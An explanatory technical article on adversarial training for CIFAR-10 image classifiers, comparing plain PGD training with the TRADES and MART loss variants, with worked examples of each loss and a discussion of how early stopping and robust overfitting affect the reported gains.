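# Do adversarial training loss variants beat plain PGD training under matched settings?

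## What is plain PGD training, and what must be held fixed to compare it with a variant?

Adversarial training trains an image classifier to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. During training, an attack algorithm alters each image to raise the classifier's error, and the classifier learns from the altered images instead of the originals. The standard recipe, from 2017, is called PGD training after its attack, projected gradient descent. Since 2019, many researchers have kept that attack loop and replaced the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The best-known replacements are TRADES, from 2019, and MART, from 2020. Both were reported to achieve higher robustness than plain PGD training had reached.

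A new method usually differs from the old one in more than its loss. Two research groups usually train for different lengths of time and stop at different points, and they sometimes test with different attacks. Any of these differences can change the score.

### Adversarial examples and the 8/255 limit

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible change to a test image could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels an altered copy that looks the same to a person.

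Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* how small changes to the inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. If a linear model has *n* inputs and its weights have average magnitude *m*, an attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by ε*mn*. This increase grows with the number of inputs, and images have many. Goodfellow et al. argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

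Most comparisons between losses use CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make. In the usual one for CIFAR-10, the attacker may move each number up or down by at most 8, independently of the others, as long as it stays between 0 and 255. Papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and write the limit of 8 as ε = 8/255, about 3% of the range. They call it an L-infinity bound because the L-infinity norm of a change is the size of its largest entry.

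Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that researchers chose limits like 8/255 so that the correct label should stay the same after any allowed change. They also assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows the model completely. They acknowledge that resisting such changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because a real attacker might instead rotate the picture or shift its colours.

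### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share that it labels correctly under every allowed change. Computing that exactly is intractable in general (NP-hard even for networks with a single layer), so researchers run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. A better attack might cause errors on some of those images, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

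Suppose a classifier gets 85 of 100 test images right, and a 20-step PGD attack (PGD-20) makes it misclassify 30 of those. Its robust accuracy under PGD-20 is 55%. A stronger attack that causes five more errors would give 50% for the same classifier, so a robust accuracy means little unless the attack is named. Some papers report robust error instead, which is 100% minus robust accuracy.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to make the model misclassify, and an image counts as robust if all four attacks fail.

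### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one problem nested inside another. For a training set of *N* images it comes to this:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\;L(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\,\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *x*ᵢ for the *i*-th image, *y*ᵢ for its correct label, and δᵢ for a change to that image from the allowed set S. Dividing the sum by *N* gives the average over the images. *L* is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 10%. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation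 is the training, which searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss small.

The formula is attractive because it guarantees that if the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no allowed change can fool the model on it. But the inner problem has many local maxima, and nobody can solve it exactly at scale. Mądry and colleagues argued that following the gradient uphill comes close enough. They started the attack from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. All the networks in that experiment were trained with cross-entropy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same holds after training with a different loss.

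### One training step

A single step of plain PGD training goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of images, typically 128, and give each a random starting change δ⁽⁰⁾ inside the ±8/255 limit.
2. Compute the cross-entropy on the altered image and its gradient with respect to the pixel values. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each value by a fixed step α in that direction, which is uphill for the loss.
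3. Clip any entry of the change that has gone past ±8/255 back to the limit. This is the projection. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been *K* of each.
4. Compute the cross-entropy on the final altered image, using the original, correct label.
5. Treat the change as a constant, compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights to reduce it.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, write steps 2 and 3 in one line:

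$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\left(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta^{(k)}}\, \ell_{\mathrm{xent}}\big(f(x+\delta^{(k)};\theta),\,y\big)\right)\right)$$

Here *f* is the network and ℓ_xent is the cross-entropy. The training attack took *K* = 10 steps of size α = 2/255. Mądry and colleagues had used seven steps of the same size.

In units of 1/255, if the change to a pixel value starts at +3 and the gradient stays positive, the change goes to 5, then 7, then 9, which the projection cuts back to 8. Ten steps of 2 cover 20 units, more than the 16 between the limits of −8 and +8, so the change can reach either limit from any starting point. Gowal and colleagues warn that, without special care, training with fewer than seven steps often produces gradient masking, in which the model's gradients mislead attacks. They found no significant benefit from using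 more than ten. A single step of size ε is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which PGD repeats with smaller steps.

It isn't obvious that step 5 is legitimate, because it ignores how the worst-case change depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem from optimisation theory. For a smooth function, the gradient at the inner maximum gives a valid direction for reducing that maximum. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because common network components are not smooth and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. They relied on the observation that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

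PGD training with ten attack steps takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, because each attack step and the weight update all need their own forward and backward pass through the network.

"Plain" means that step 4 uses only cross-entropy on attacked images. The 2014 version by Goodfellow and colleagues instead gave equal weight to the losses on clean and attacked images. TRADES and MART both change step 4, and TRADES also changes the quantity that step 2 increases.

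### The networks that recur

Most published comparisons on CIFAR-10 use one of three networks. ResNet-18 is an 18-layer residual network, in which shortcut connections carry a block's input past the block and add it to the output. It takes the least compute of the three. WRN-28-10 is a "wide" residual network with 28 layers, ten times the basic width, and about 36 million parameters. WRN-34-10 has the same width and 34 layers. Network size matters more for robust classification than for ordinary classification because a robust classifier needs a more complicated decision boundary. It has to keep the whole box of allowed changes around each image on the correct side of that boundary, while an ordinary classifier only has to keep the image itself there.

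### What can differ between two papers

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compiled the settings of 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10 from their papers and code. The methods used three different values of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights at each update. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256 images, and training lasted between 30 and 300 epochs, or passes through the training images.

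Two published implementations differ in more than the loss. According to Pang and colleagues, the released TRADES code used a weight decay of 2×10⁻⁴ and a Gaussian random start. The plain PGD training in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) used a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴ and a uniform random start. TRADES also generated its attacks with batch normalisation in "eval" mode, while Rice and colleagues used "train" mode. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal values using a mean and a variance, which come from the current batch in train mode and from stored running averages in eval mode. A gap in robust accuracy between the two implementations would therefore reflect these three differences as well as the loss.

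The table lists the settings that a fair comparison has to hold fixed.

| Setting | Examples from published work | Why it could change robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-18, WRN-28-10, WRN-34-10 | A larger network can fit a more complicated boundary. |
| Training data | CIFAR-10 alone, or with 500,000 extra images | Additional images help the network generalise to unseen ones. |
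| Epochs and learning-rate schedule | 30 to 300 epochs; sudden drops or a smooth decline in the size of weight updates | Robust accuracy can peak and then fall, so the schedule affects where a run ends. |
| Weight decay | 1×10⁻⁴, 2×10⁻⁴, 5×10⁻⁴ | A weaker penalty lets the network overfit earlier. |
| Batch-norm mode during the attack | train, eval | In train mode, half-finished attack images enter the averages that the network uses at test time. |
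| Checkpoint selection | last epoch, best on held-out images, best on test images | The best moment of a run scores higher than the last, and choosing it on the test set leaks test information. |
| Exact perturbation size | 0.031, or 8/255 (about 0.0314) | The smaller limit leaves the attacker slightly less room. |
| Evaluation attack | PGD-10, PGD-20, AutoAttack | A weaker attack misses more adversarial examples. |
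| Number of seeds (independent random runs) | one, two, three | Runs differ by chance, and a lucky one can pass for an improvement. |

Activation functions, softened training labels and averaging of the weights over time also vary between papers, and they must be held fixed too.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes as the most widely used standardised benchmark for robustness. It fixes the threat model and tests every entry with AutoAttack, which covers two rows of the table. However, Pan and Yao (2026) object in *FastAT Benchmark* that its entries still differ in architecture, training budget and data, so a higher rank may come from a bigger network or more images.

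### The question, stated precisely

Write *R*(loss, *s*) for the robust accuracy that a loss reaches under settings *s*, where *s* covers every row of the table, the evaluation attack included. A paper that proposes a variant typically reports its own result under its own settings *s*₁ and compares it with a figure for plain PGD training under older settings *s*₀. The reported gain then splits into two parts:

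$$R(\text{variant}, s_1) - R(\text{plain}, s_0) = \underbrace{R(\text{variant}, s_1) - R(\text{plain}, s_1)}_{\text{due to the loss}} + \underbrace{R(\text{plain}, s_1) - R(\text{plain}, s_0)}_{\text{due to the settings}}$$

The question is how large the first bracket is. Answering it requires one extra experiment, retraining the plain method under *s*₁. A comparison has matched settings when it includes this run and only the loss differs.

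Pan and Yao's benchmark is an example of a matched comparison, though it covers substitutes for PGD training that need less compute, not TRADES or MART. They train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method for 100 epochs, using the same learning-rate schedule, a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴ and no outside data. They set aside 1,000 training images, keep the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on them, and average results over three seeds.

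Applying weight averaging and softened labels to every method, as Pan and Yao do, can still favor one method, because one loss may benefit more from weight averaging than another. Their conclusion that this gives no method an advantage therefore does not follow. In the notation above, the first bracket can depend on *s*₁, and a single matched comparison measures it at only one value of *s*₁.

Pang and colleagues point out that poorly chosen settings can hide a real improvement, and settings tuned for plain PGD training may well be poor ones for a variant. The alternative to shared settings is to tune each method separately on held-out images, with the same number of trials for each. But TRADES has one more parameter to tune than plain PGD training, the weight β on its extra loss term. Changing β also shifts the balance between clean and robust accuracy, so a comparison has to report both.

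## What do TRADES and MART change in the training loss?

Plain PGD training minimizes cross-entropy on attacked images. TRADES, which was motivated by a theorem, uses cross-entropy on clean images instead and adds a penalty on the difference between the model's predictions on clean and attacked images. MART, which was motivated by an experiment, keeps the cross-entropy on attacked images and adds a margin term and a similar penalty whose weight varies by image.

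### Splitting robust error in two

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derive TRADES for a problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The model outputs a single score f(x), and the sign of the score is the predicted class. An image counts towards the robust error if the model gets it wrong under some allowed change. Either the model already misclassifies the clean image, which is a natural error, or it classifies the clean image correctly but an allowed change can carry it across the decision boundary, which is a boundary error. No image falls into both groups, so the two add up:

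$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

In the earlier example of 100 test images, the model misclassified 15 clean images and the attack changed its answer on another 30, so its robust error was 45%.

Reducing one part can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1 and the correct label flips every ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a flip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers +1 is wrong on half the inputs, and no attack can change its answer, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%. The example shows that a trade-off can exist, but it may not apply to photographs, because it needs the correct label to change within the attacker's reach, and researchers try to rule that out by choosing a limit like 8/255.

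### The theorem

Error rates are counts, which have no useful gradient, so training needs a substitute. Zhang and colleagues use a surrogate loss φ, such as the hinge loss φ(a) = max(0, 1 − a), and require it to be classification-calibrated. Roughly, this means that a model that minimises φ also predicts the more likely class.

For the natural error they rely on a result from 2006 that bounds it in terms of the average of φ(f(x)y). For the boundary error they use the sign of a product. If an attacked copy x′ lands on the other side of the boundary from x, then f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs and f(x)f(x′) is negative. The hinge loss of a negative number is more than 1. So if one takes the largest value of φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) over all allowed changes, where λ is any positive constant, the result is at least 1 on every boundary error and at least 0 elsewhere. Its average cannot be smaller than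 the boundary error. Together the two bounds give the theorem:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{X'}\,\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)$$

Here the starred quantities are the lowest values any classifier can reach, R_φ is the average of φ(f(x)y), and ψ is a function that depends on φ. For the hinge loss, ψ returns its input unchanged.

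The inequality holds for every data distribution and classifier, so if training pushes the right-hand side close to zero, the robust error must be close to the best possible natural error. A companion theorem shows that the bound is tight, in the sense that some distribution and classifier come arbitrarily close to equality. No bound of the same form can therefore be uniformly better, but this one may still be loose on a given dataset. Zhang and colleagues tested it on handwritten 1s and 3s and found that the two sides differed by 0.006 to 0.007. The robust error in that test was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it bounds.

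The theorem also does not rank TRADES above plain PGD training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the plain objective is also an upper bound on robust error, though they argue that it may be loose. Either bound can be the closer one, as two examples with the hinge loss and λ = 1 show. For an image with label +1, a clean score of 2 and a worst attacked score of 0.4, the plain loss is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The TRADES loss is closer to the robust error of 0, at 0 for the clean part plus 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 for the boundary part. If the clean score is 0.5 and the worst attacked score is 0.2, the robust error is still 0, but the plain loss is closer, at 0.8 compared with 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 for TRADES.

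### The TRADES loss in practice

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and for that case Zhang and colleagues offer what they call a heuristic extension. Let *p* be the list of class probabilities that the model gives the clean image, *q* the list for the attacked copy, and *y* the correct class. The loss on one image, as people implement it, is

$$\ell_{\text{TRADES}} = -\log p_y + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

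Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one list of probabilities is from another, and is zero when the two are identical. The plain PGD loss is also a KL divergence, from the correct label (probability 1 on the right class) to the model's prediction on the attacked image. For the attacked image, TRADES replaces the label with the model's own prediction on the clean image. It uses the label only in the cross-entropy on the clean image.

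The theorem motivates this formula but doesn't guarantee anything about it, because the two differ in several ways. Zhang and colleagues say they dropped the function ψ to make implementation simpler. Instead of dividing the product inside φ by λ, the formula multiplies the whole penalty by β, which is 1/λ. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so it may underestimate the penalty. The KL term also no longer bounds the boundary error, because it can be below 1 when the attack succeeds. For example, if a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 51% on the clean image and 49% on the attacked one, the attack has changed the predicted class, but the divergence is only 0.0008, or about 0.005 when multiplied by 6.

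Later theory covers the multi-class case with different losses. In *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, Awasthi, Mao and colleagues derive "smooth adversarial losses" from standard multi-class ones and prove consistency results for them. A loss is consistent here if minimising it also minimises the robust error within a given family of models.

TRADES also changes the training attack. Plain PGD moves the image to lower the probability of the correct class. The TRADES attack instead moves it to increase the divergence between the model's prediction and its prediction on the clean image, without using the label. This divergence is zero at the clean image, its lowest possible value, so the gradient there is also zero and gives the attack no direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore first add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about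 a quarter of one pixel level. The Torchattacks library implements the same procedure, with the same noise, as a stand-alone attack called TPGD.

### What β does

A larger weight β favors stability over accuracy on clean images. Both predictions in the KL term depend on the model's parameters, so training can shrink this penalty by moving the attacked prediction towards the clean one or by making the clean prediction less confident. A model that gave every image the same probabilities would have zero penalty. A very large β would lead to such a model, which is the always-+1 classifier of the toy example.

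Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and tested each model with PGD-20.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 6.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points, with most of the robust gain achieved by β = 3. Zhang and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10 in their code documentation. They used β = 6 for their headline result, 56.61% on a WRN-34-10, compared with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model. Other researchers re-examined this gap in 2020.

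### The experiment behind MART

Strictly defined, an adversarial example starts from an image that the model classifies correctly. But during adversarial training, the model misclassifies many training images even before the attack changes them. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) asked in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* whether these images should be treated separately.

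The MART paper trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD until it reached 87% accuracy on the training images. It then compared the 13% that the network misclassified with an equally large group of correctly classified images. To do this, it retrained the same network several times, changing the treatment of only one group each time, and measured robust accuracy under PGD-20.

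Wang and colleagues found that leaving the misclassified group unattacked during training drastically reduced the final robustness, while doing the same to the correctly classified group had only a slight effect. Attacking the misclassified group with one gradient step instead of ten barely changed robustness, but the same change on the correctly classified group tended to reduce it. Keeping the full attack and adding a KL penalty like the one in TRADES helped on both groups, and more on the misclassified one. They concluded that for misclassified images the loss matters much more than the strength of the training attack.

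The experiment confounds misclassification with difficulty. The misclassified images are close to the decision boundary or beyond it, whereas most correctly classified images are presumably easier. A comparison group of images that the network only just got right would have separated the two effects. The distinction may not matter much for designing a loss, since MART uses a sliding scale instead of a strict division.

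### The MART loss

Wang and colleagues first define which errors to count. They add one to the count for every image whose attacked copy the model misclassifies. For images that the model already misclassifies when clean, they also add one if the attack changes the predicted class. They leave out this second count for correctly classified images because it would duplicate the first.

To get something trainable, they replace each of the three yes-or-no conditions with a smooth quantity:

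$$\ell_{\text{MART}} = \underbrace{-\log q_y - \log\big(1 - \max_{k\neq y} q_k\big)}_{\text{boosted cross-entropy}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\,(1 - p_y)$$

λ weights the penalty, as β does in TRADES. The attack that produces *q* maximises ordinary cross-entropy, as in plain PGD training.

MART's boosted cross-entropy adds a margin term to the plain loss. Suppose the attacked probabilities are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) for one image and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for another, and class 1 is the true class in both. Plain cross-entropy is 0.916 for both images, although the model gets the first wrong and the second right. The margin term depends on the probability of the strongest wrong class, so it is 0.693 for the first image and 0.357 for the second. Wang and colleagues say they add the term because attacked images need a stronger classifier, and that other boosted losses might work as well.

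The last factor is one minus the probability the model gives the correct class on the clean image. It replaces a yes-or-no indicator of whether the model misclassifies that image, and is near 0 for a confident correct prediction and near 1 for a confident wrong one. The factor varies smoothly, so training can also lower the loss by raising that probability. This matters because MART has no separate cross-entropy on clean images.

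Two terms in MART's loss can conflict on a misclassified image. The KL term pulls the attacked prediction towards the clean prediction, which is wrong, while the boosted cross-entropy pulls it towards the correct label. Wang and colleagues argue that minimising the classification error directly may be too hard for such images, and that the KL term at least makes the output stable.

In ablations on a ResNet-18, removing MART's KL term, its (1 − clean probability) factor or both clearly reduced robustness. Replacing the boosted cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy did too. Switching the training attack's objective from cross-entropy to KL, which TRADES introduced, brought no benefit, at least within MART.

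### A worked example

In a three-class example where class 1 is correct, the model assigns probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to the clean image and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) to the attacked copy, so the attack succeeds. We use the same attacked copy for all three losses to compare them on equal terms, although TRADES would generate its own. All logarithms are natural.

The plain PGD loss is −log 0.4 = 0.916. For TRADES, the clean cross-entropy is −log 0.7 = 0.357, and the divergence is

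$$0.7\log\tfrac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2\log\tfrac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.1\log\tfrac{0.1}{0.1} = 0.392 - 0.183 + 0 = 0.208$$

With β = 6, the TRADES total is 0.357 + 1.251, or about 1.61. For MART with λ = 5, the boosted cross-entropy is 0.916 + 0.693 = 1.609. The divergence is multiplied by 5 × (1 − 0.7) = 1.5, which adds 0.313 and brings the total to about 1.92. These totals don't show which loss trains the more robust model, because training depends on how a loss changes with the model's weights, not on its size.

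Now suppose the clean probability of class 1 drops to 0.3, so the model misclassifies the image before any attack. The clean probabilities are (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and the attacked ones are (0.08, 0.82, 0.10). The divergence is 0.209, almost the same as before, which isolates the effect of the weighting.

| | Clean image correct: 0.7 on class 1 | Clean image misclassified: 0.3 on class 1 |
|---|---|---|
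| Plain PGD loss | 0.92 | 2.53 |
| TRADES: clean cross-entropy | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| TRADES: weight on the divergence | 6 | 6 |
| TRADES: penalty | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| **TRADES total** | **1.61** | **2.46** |
| MART: boosted cross-entropy | 1.61 | 4.24 |
| MART: weight on the divergence | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| MART: penalty | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| **MART total** | **1.92** | **4.97** |

The TRADES penalty stays at 1.25, while the MART penalty more than doubles. For an image with a clean probability of 0.95 on the correct class, MART's weight would drop to 0.25, so the loss would be almost entirely the boosted cross-entropy. With λ = 5, MART's weight is always below the 6 that TRADES applies to every image.

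The misclassified image also shows how the two attacks differ. An attacked prediction of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) would be correct, but its divergence from the clean prediction is 0.208, almost the same as that of the incorrect prediction (0.08, 0.82, 0.10). Because KL scores the two almost equally, an attack that maximises it can push a misclassified image towards the right answer, whereas an attack that maximises cross-entropy always pushes the image away from it.

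### Which way round the divergence goes

KL divergence is not symmetric. In the first case above, swapping *p* and *q* raises it from 0.208 to 0.234 and the TRADES loss to 1.76. The TRADES paper does not fix the order. Its formula puts the attacked prediction where the label normally goes, but the paper allows the clean and attacked predictions to be swapped.

The code confirms the order of the KL divergence in the formulas above. PyTorch's *KLDivLoss*, which these implementations call, takes the logarithm of the prediction as its first argument and the reference distribution as its second. *Friendly Adversarial Training*, the repository for a method that cuts the training attack short, has versions of both losses, and its comments credit the released TRADES and MART code. Both versions pass the attacked prediction as the first argument. The MART version passes the clean probabilities as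 the second, which gives KL(*p*‖*q*). Wang and colleagues write the TRADES penalty the same way in their comparison of losses.

The value of λ for MART is less settled. Wang and colleagues used 5 for their main results and 6 when they tested the loss's components. The repository's default is 6. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also uses 6 and attributes that value to the original paper. In the worked example, raising λ from 5 to 6 increases the loss from 1.92 to 1.98.

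### What the MART paper claimed

Wang and colleagues' main result comes from a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and PGD-20 as the attack. For each run, they report the last checkpoint and the one with the highest robust accuracy.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20, best checkpoint | PGD-20, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 87.30% | 52.68% | 49.31% |
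| TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% | 53.16% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 57.39% |

The paper emphasises the last checkpoints, where MART leads plain PGD training by 8.1 points and leads TRADES by 4.2. At the best checkpoints, those leads shrink to 5.9 and 2.2 points, so a good part of the reported gain depends on when training stops. MART's clean accuracy was also 3.1 points lower than that of plain PGD training. Under the CW attack, a version of PGD that maximises a margin instead of cross-entropy, MART's best checkpoint fell to 54.58%, compared with 50.73% for plain PGD training and 51.98% for TRADES.

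In a second comparison on CIFAR-10, MART reached 55.57% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 50.25% for TRADES and 47.55% for plain PGD training. The TRADES result and that model's clean accuracy of 82.90% both match, to two decimal places, the figures Zhang and colleagues had published for a ResNet-18 with β = 4. Separate training runs rarely agree that closely, so Wang and colleagues probably took the numbers from the earlier paper. If they did, the comparison was not matched, because Zhang and colleagues started from a learning rate of 0.1 and used a perturbation limit of 0.031, while Wang and colleagues started from 0.01 and used 8/255.

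### Other ways to change the loss

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow tied the clean and attacked predictions together in 2018, a year before TRADES. Their method, adversarial logit pairing, penalises the distance between the model's raw class scores (its logits) on the clean and attacked images. It adds this penalty to the cross-entropy loss, and its attack also maximises cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues stress that the TRADES penalty, unlike a squared or straight-line distance, is classification-calibrated. This distinction is weaker than it seems, because their theorems don't cover the multi-class KL penalty either.

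Other methods change how much the training attack may alter an image. *MMA Training* (2018), short for max-margin adversarial training, gives each image its own limit instead of a fixed 8/255. An image's margin is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it. For a correctly classified image, the method finds approximately that change and minimises the classification loss on the altered image, which pushes the decision boundary away from the original. For a misclassified image, it minimises cross-entropy on the clean version.

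Instance reweighting changes how much each image counts in the loss but keeps the loss's form. According to *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023), GAIRAT bases each image's weight on a "geometry value", in practice the number of PGD steps needed to fool the model. Images that need fewer steps count for more. MAIL, from 2021, uses the gap between the probability of the correct class and that of the most probable wrong class. In their basic forms, GAIRAT and MAIL reweight the whole loss on an image, while MART applies a similar weighting only to its KL penalty. The gains first reported for reweighting depended heavily on the test attack.

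*Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) changes the divergence itself. It splits KL into a weighted squared error between class scores and a cross-entropy that uses one prediction as a soft label. It then modifies the squared-error part so that it always contributes to training, and adds information averaged over a whole class to the loss so that one odd image has less influence. The resulting loss can replace KL in a TRADES-style objective, and the paper reports a leading result on RobustBench with it.

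The table sets out the methods by the parts of the loss they use.

| Method | Loss on clean images | Loss on attacked images | Penalty on the gap between them | What varies by image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | none | cross-entropy | none | nothing |
| Adversarial logit pairing | cross-entropy | cross-entropy | distance between logits | nothing |
| TRADES | cross-entropy | none | KL | nothing |
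| MART | none | boosted cross-entropy | KL | weight of the penalty |
| MMA | cross-entropy, if misclassified | cross-entropy, if correctly classified | none | size of the allowed change |
| GAIRAT, MAIL | none | cross-entropy | none | weight of the whole loss |
| Decoupled KL, TRADES-style | cross-entropy | none | modified KL | nothing |

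## Did early stopping account for the gain first reported for TRADES?

Early stopping accounts for most of the gain first reported for TRADES. In 2020, Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training reaches its best robust accuracy soon after the learning rate first drops, and then gets worse. The published TRADES result came from a model whose training had stopped near this peak, while the plain PGD baseline had probably trained well past it. When Rice and colleagues compared the best checkpoint from each method, the gain disappeared. Their experiment doesn't establish whether the TRADES loss helps, because the two runs also differed in other settings.

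### The original comparison

The 2019 claim was that TRADES reached 56.61% robust accuracy, compared with 47.04% for plain PGD training. In robust error, the measure Rice and colleagues use, these results are 43.4% and 53.0% respectively, a gap of 9.6 points.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that TRADES reached about 57% robust accuracy "in the same setting" in which earlier defences had reached no more than about 47%. They used the same attack on TRADES and the plain PGD baseline, with 20 steps of size 0.003 within a limit of 0.031, but the training probably differed. The baseline was probably Mądry and colleagues' own model and not a new run, because its clean accuracy was 87.30%, whereas a plain PGD model that Zhang and colleagues trained for a separate test had 85.49%.

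With β = 1, TRADES had 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, ahead of the baseline on both, so the reported advantage was not simply a trade of clean accuracy for robustness. But that comparison used the same baseline, so it has the same weakness.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary image classifiers can usually fit the training set almost perfectly without losing test accuracy, so practitioners tend to train for as long as they can. Rice and colleagues found that doing this in adversarial training raises robust test error, an effect they called robust overfitting. They replicated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with a wide residual network, training for 200 epochs and dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error under ten-step PGD fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate drop, then climbed, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs.

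Rice and colleagues released epoch-by-epoch training logs in their code repository, *robust overfitting* (2020). The run below used a ResNet-18, with a single drop in the learning rate after 60 epochs.

| Epochs completed | Robust error, training images | Robust error, test images | Clean error, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (just before the drop) | 54.0% | 52.8% | 26.6% |
| 61 | 47.7% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
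| 65 (best checkpoint) | 43.7% | 47.4% | 18.9% |
| 110 (end) | 36.1% | 51.9% | 16.7% |

Between epochs 65 and 110, the network became more robust to attacks on the training images but less robust to attacks on new ones. By the end, it had lost most of the robustness it gained from the drop in the learning rate. Clean test error kept falling meanwhile, so a researcher who watched only clean accuracy would have seen no reason to stop training.

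Robust overfitting still appeared when Rice and colleagues changed the learning rate schedule to many small drops, a linear decline, a cosine curve, or a cycle in which the rate rises and then falls. None of these schedules produced a best checkpoint as good as the sudden drop's. Doubling the width of the wide network didn't prevent overfitting either. It lowered the best robust error to 41.8%, but the error rose to 48.8% by the end of training.

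The effect also appeared on SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes), and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

| Dataset | Limit (L-infinity) | Best robust error | Final robust error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
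| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet increase is the largest and the least reliable. Rice and colleagues continued training an existing model instead of starting a new one, and its robust error had a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five epochs. The increases on the three smaller datasets ranged from 1.2 to 5.7 points under an L2 limit, which bounds the overall length of the change rather than the change in each pixel value.

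### Causes and remedies

Rice and colleagues tested several standard remedies for overfitting on a ResNet-18. The final robust error was 53.0% with an L1 penalty on the size of the weights, 48.8% with cutout, which masks a patch of each training image, and 49.1% with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Early stopping did better than all three, at 46.9%. Only early stopping combined with extra training images did clearly better than early stopping alone.

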